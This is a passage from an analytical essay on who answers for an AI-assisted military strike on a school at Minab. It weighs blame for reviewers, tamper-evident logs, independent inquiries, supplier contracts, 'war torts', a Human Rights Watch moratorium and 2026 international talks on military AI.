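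Christo's analyst is an obvious candidate to answer for the strike because the analyst's name is on the approval. But other people chose the Facebook data, the threshold, the unchecked translation and the three-minute limit. Bo borrows the term "forced error" for a human mistake that earlier parts of a system made inevitable.

One way to judge whether an officer is to blame for a wrongful strike is to ask what other competent officers would have done with the same information and time. If nearly all of them would have approved it, punishing this officer would not make the next strike safer, and investigators should look at whoever designed the review. If most would have opened the file or asked for drone surveillance, the officer has more to answer for. Seniority is not decisive, since a junior analyst who knowingly ignores a relevant warning may deserve blame, while a general who saw a plausible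 file with no visible problems may not.

Having a human decide gives investigators a name to start with, but it secures accountability only if that person has the means to reach a different decision. The experiments on reviewers and the officers' accounts from Gaza suggest that armies can't assume this.

### Remedies

Keeping records is the least controversial reform. Bo recommends logs that let investigators trace each decision, and mentions audit trails based on blockchain, which stores entries so that later changes can be detected. A useful log would preserve the score, the threshold, the sources on the officer's screen, any warnings and how long the officer spent on the file. At Minab, such a log could show who dismissed an alert and whether anyone opened a recent image.

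Tamper-proof storage does not make a log entry true or complete. An officer can type "verified" without verifying anything. Logs cannot fully show why a model produced a score, but they can preserve the inputs and the model version so that experts can run the model again.

Someone independent then has to read the records. The Pentagon appointed a general from outside the chain of command to lead its Minab inquiry, which is better than letting those involved investigate themselves. But the general still reports within the same military, and Kumar argues that an administrative inquiry cannot by itself meet the duty to prosecute war crimes and repair the harm. An earlier case supports her concern. After American forces repeatedly struck a hospital in Kunduz, Afghanistan, in 2015, the military found that some personnel had broken the law of armed conflict but imposed only minimal discipline.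 It said the label "war crimes" was typically reserved for intentional acts.

The UN mission, by contrast, was independent but lacked access. A stronger arrangement would give an outside body cleared access to the logs and the power to publish a summary. Publication matters because even a thorough report does little for families who cannot read it. In June, Amnesty International USA complained in *Four Months After Horrific Minab School Airstrike, Accountability Delayed* (2026) that the public was no closer to answers from the authorities. In July, Mabourakh (2026), in *The Investigation Into the Minab Elementary School Bombing Is Done*, accused the administration of stonewalling.

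Armies could impose duties on suppliers through contracts without waiting for new legislation. A contract might require a supplier to display the age of each record, keep logs that outsiders can read, disclose known error rates and cooperate with investigations. This would not help if the army wants speed more than caution, since only the army can enforce the contract. Legislation could extend the duties to every supplier and give someone else the power to enforce them.

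None of these measures compensates anyone. The United States sometimes makes *ex gratia* payments, which are voluntary and made without admitting wrongdoing. The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof has proposed "war torts", under which states would pay for civilian harm whether or not the attack was lawful. Families would not have to prove what an officer believed or how a model worked. The cost might also encourage armies to measure their errors. But a rich state could treat the payments as a routine expense, and if no one investigated the strike, its cause might go uncorrected.

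In a 2026 briefing, Human Rights Watch calls for an immediate moratorium on using any AI system "as the basis for targeting decisions". The moratorium would last until states ensure, among other things, that the systems are reliable and traceable, do not use unsuitable data, and operate at a speed and scale that users can mentally handle. Human Rights Watch also wants accessible ways for victims to obtain redress.

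The moratorium is the only one of these proposals that would prevent strikes directly instead of explaining or paying for them afterwards. Its effect would depend heavily on how "basis" is defined. The Israeli military already says that no tool is the sole basis for a target, so it could claim to comply without changing anything. A broad definition would also cover a well-tested program that recognises rocket launchers. The moratorium might have prevented many strikes on people Lavender marked. It would probably not have removed the Minab school from the target list, because that entry came from an old database. It might also have discouraged the use of software that could have spotted the school's fence.

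A narrower moratorium would be easier to defend. It could cover only membership scores and other outputs that reviewers cannot check against independent evidence, so armies could still use software that finds visible weapons or flags outdated files. Human Rights Watch could fairly object that armies would decide for themselves which outputs reviewers can check, and that is another reason to give outsiders access to the records.

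### Where governments stand

Most governments have so far preferred broad commitments over prohibitions. States have endorsed a political declaration on responsible military use of AI, a Paris declaration on human control, and statements from several international summits. Human Rights Watch complains that the language of "responsibility" in these documents is so imprecise that it may obscure duties states already have.

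In June 2026, governments and other participants met in Geneva under a UN General Assembly resolution for informal exchanges on military AI, not treaty negotiations. Human Rights Watch's briefing for the meeting urged states to clarify how existing law applies to decision support, identify where new law is needed, and develop common practices for testing, auditing and reviewing systems after use.

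In the United States, the pressure has come mainly from Democrats in Congress. Kumar reports that more than 120 Democratic members asked whether the Pentagon would investigate Minab as a possible war crime, and that 46 Democratic senators asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth whether he was complying with rules meant to prevent such crimes. Congress cannot compel an answer by letter, but it can hold hearings, issue subpoenas and attach conditions to funding. Passing a law is not always enough. Congress wrote the Pentagon's civilian protection centre into law in 2023, but ProPublica found that, under Hegseth, 90 per cent of the military's civilian harm teams were gone.

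Governments have moved further on autonomous weapons. On 21 November 2026, states at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for them, according to The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*. Experts have two years to draft the rules, and states have not decided whether they will be legally binding.

Under the usual definition, those rules would not cover Lavender or Maven when a person approves each target. Human Rights Watch also separates the two subjects, leaving autonomous weapons out of its briefing on decision support. But little separates them in practice. Bo notes that developers can modify some targeting systems to no longer require human approval. Conversely, an army could take a weapon outside the rules by adding a button for an officer to press. The drafters could prevent this by defining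 human control to exclude a 20-second approval without access to the evidence, but the reported agreement does not commit them to do so.
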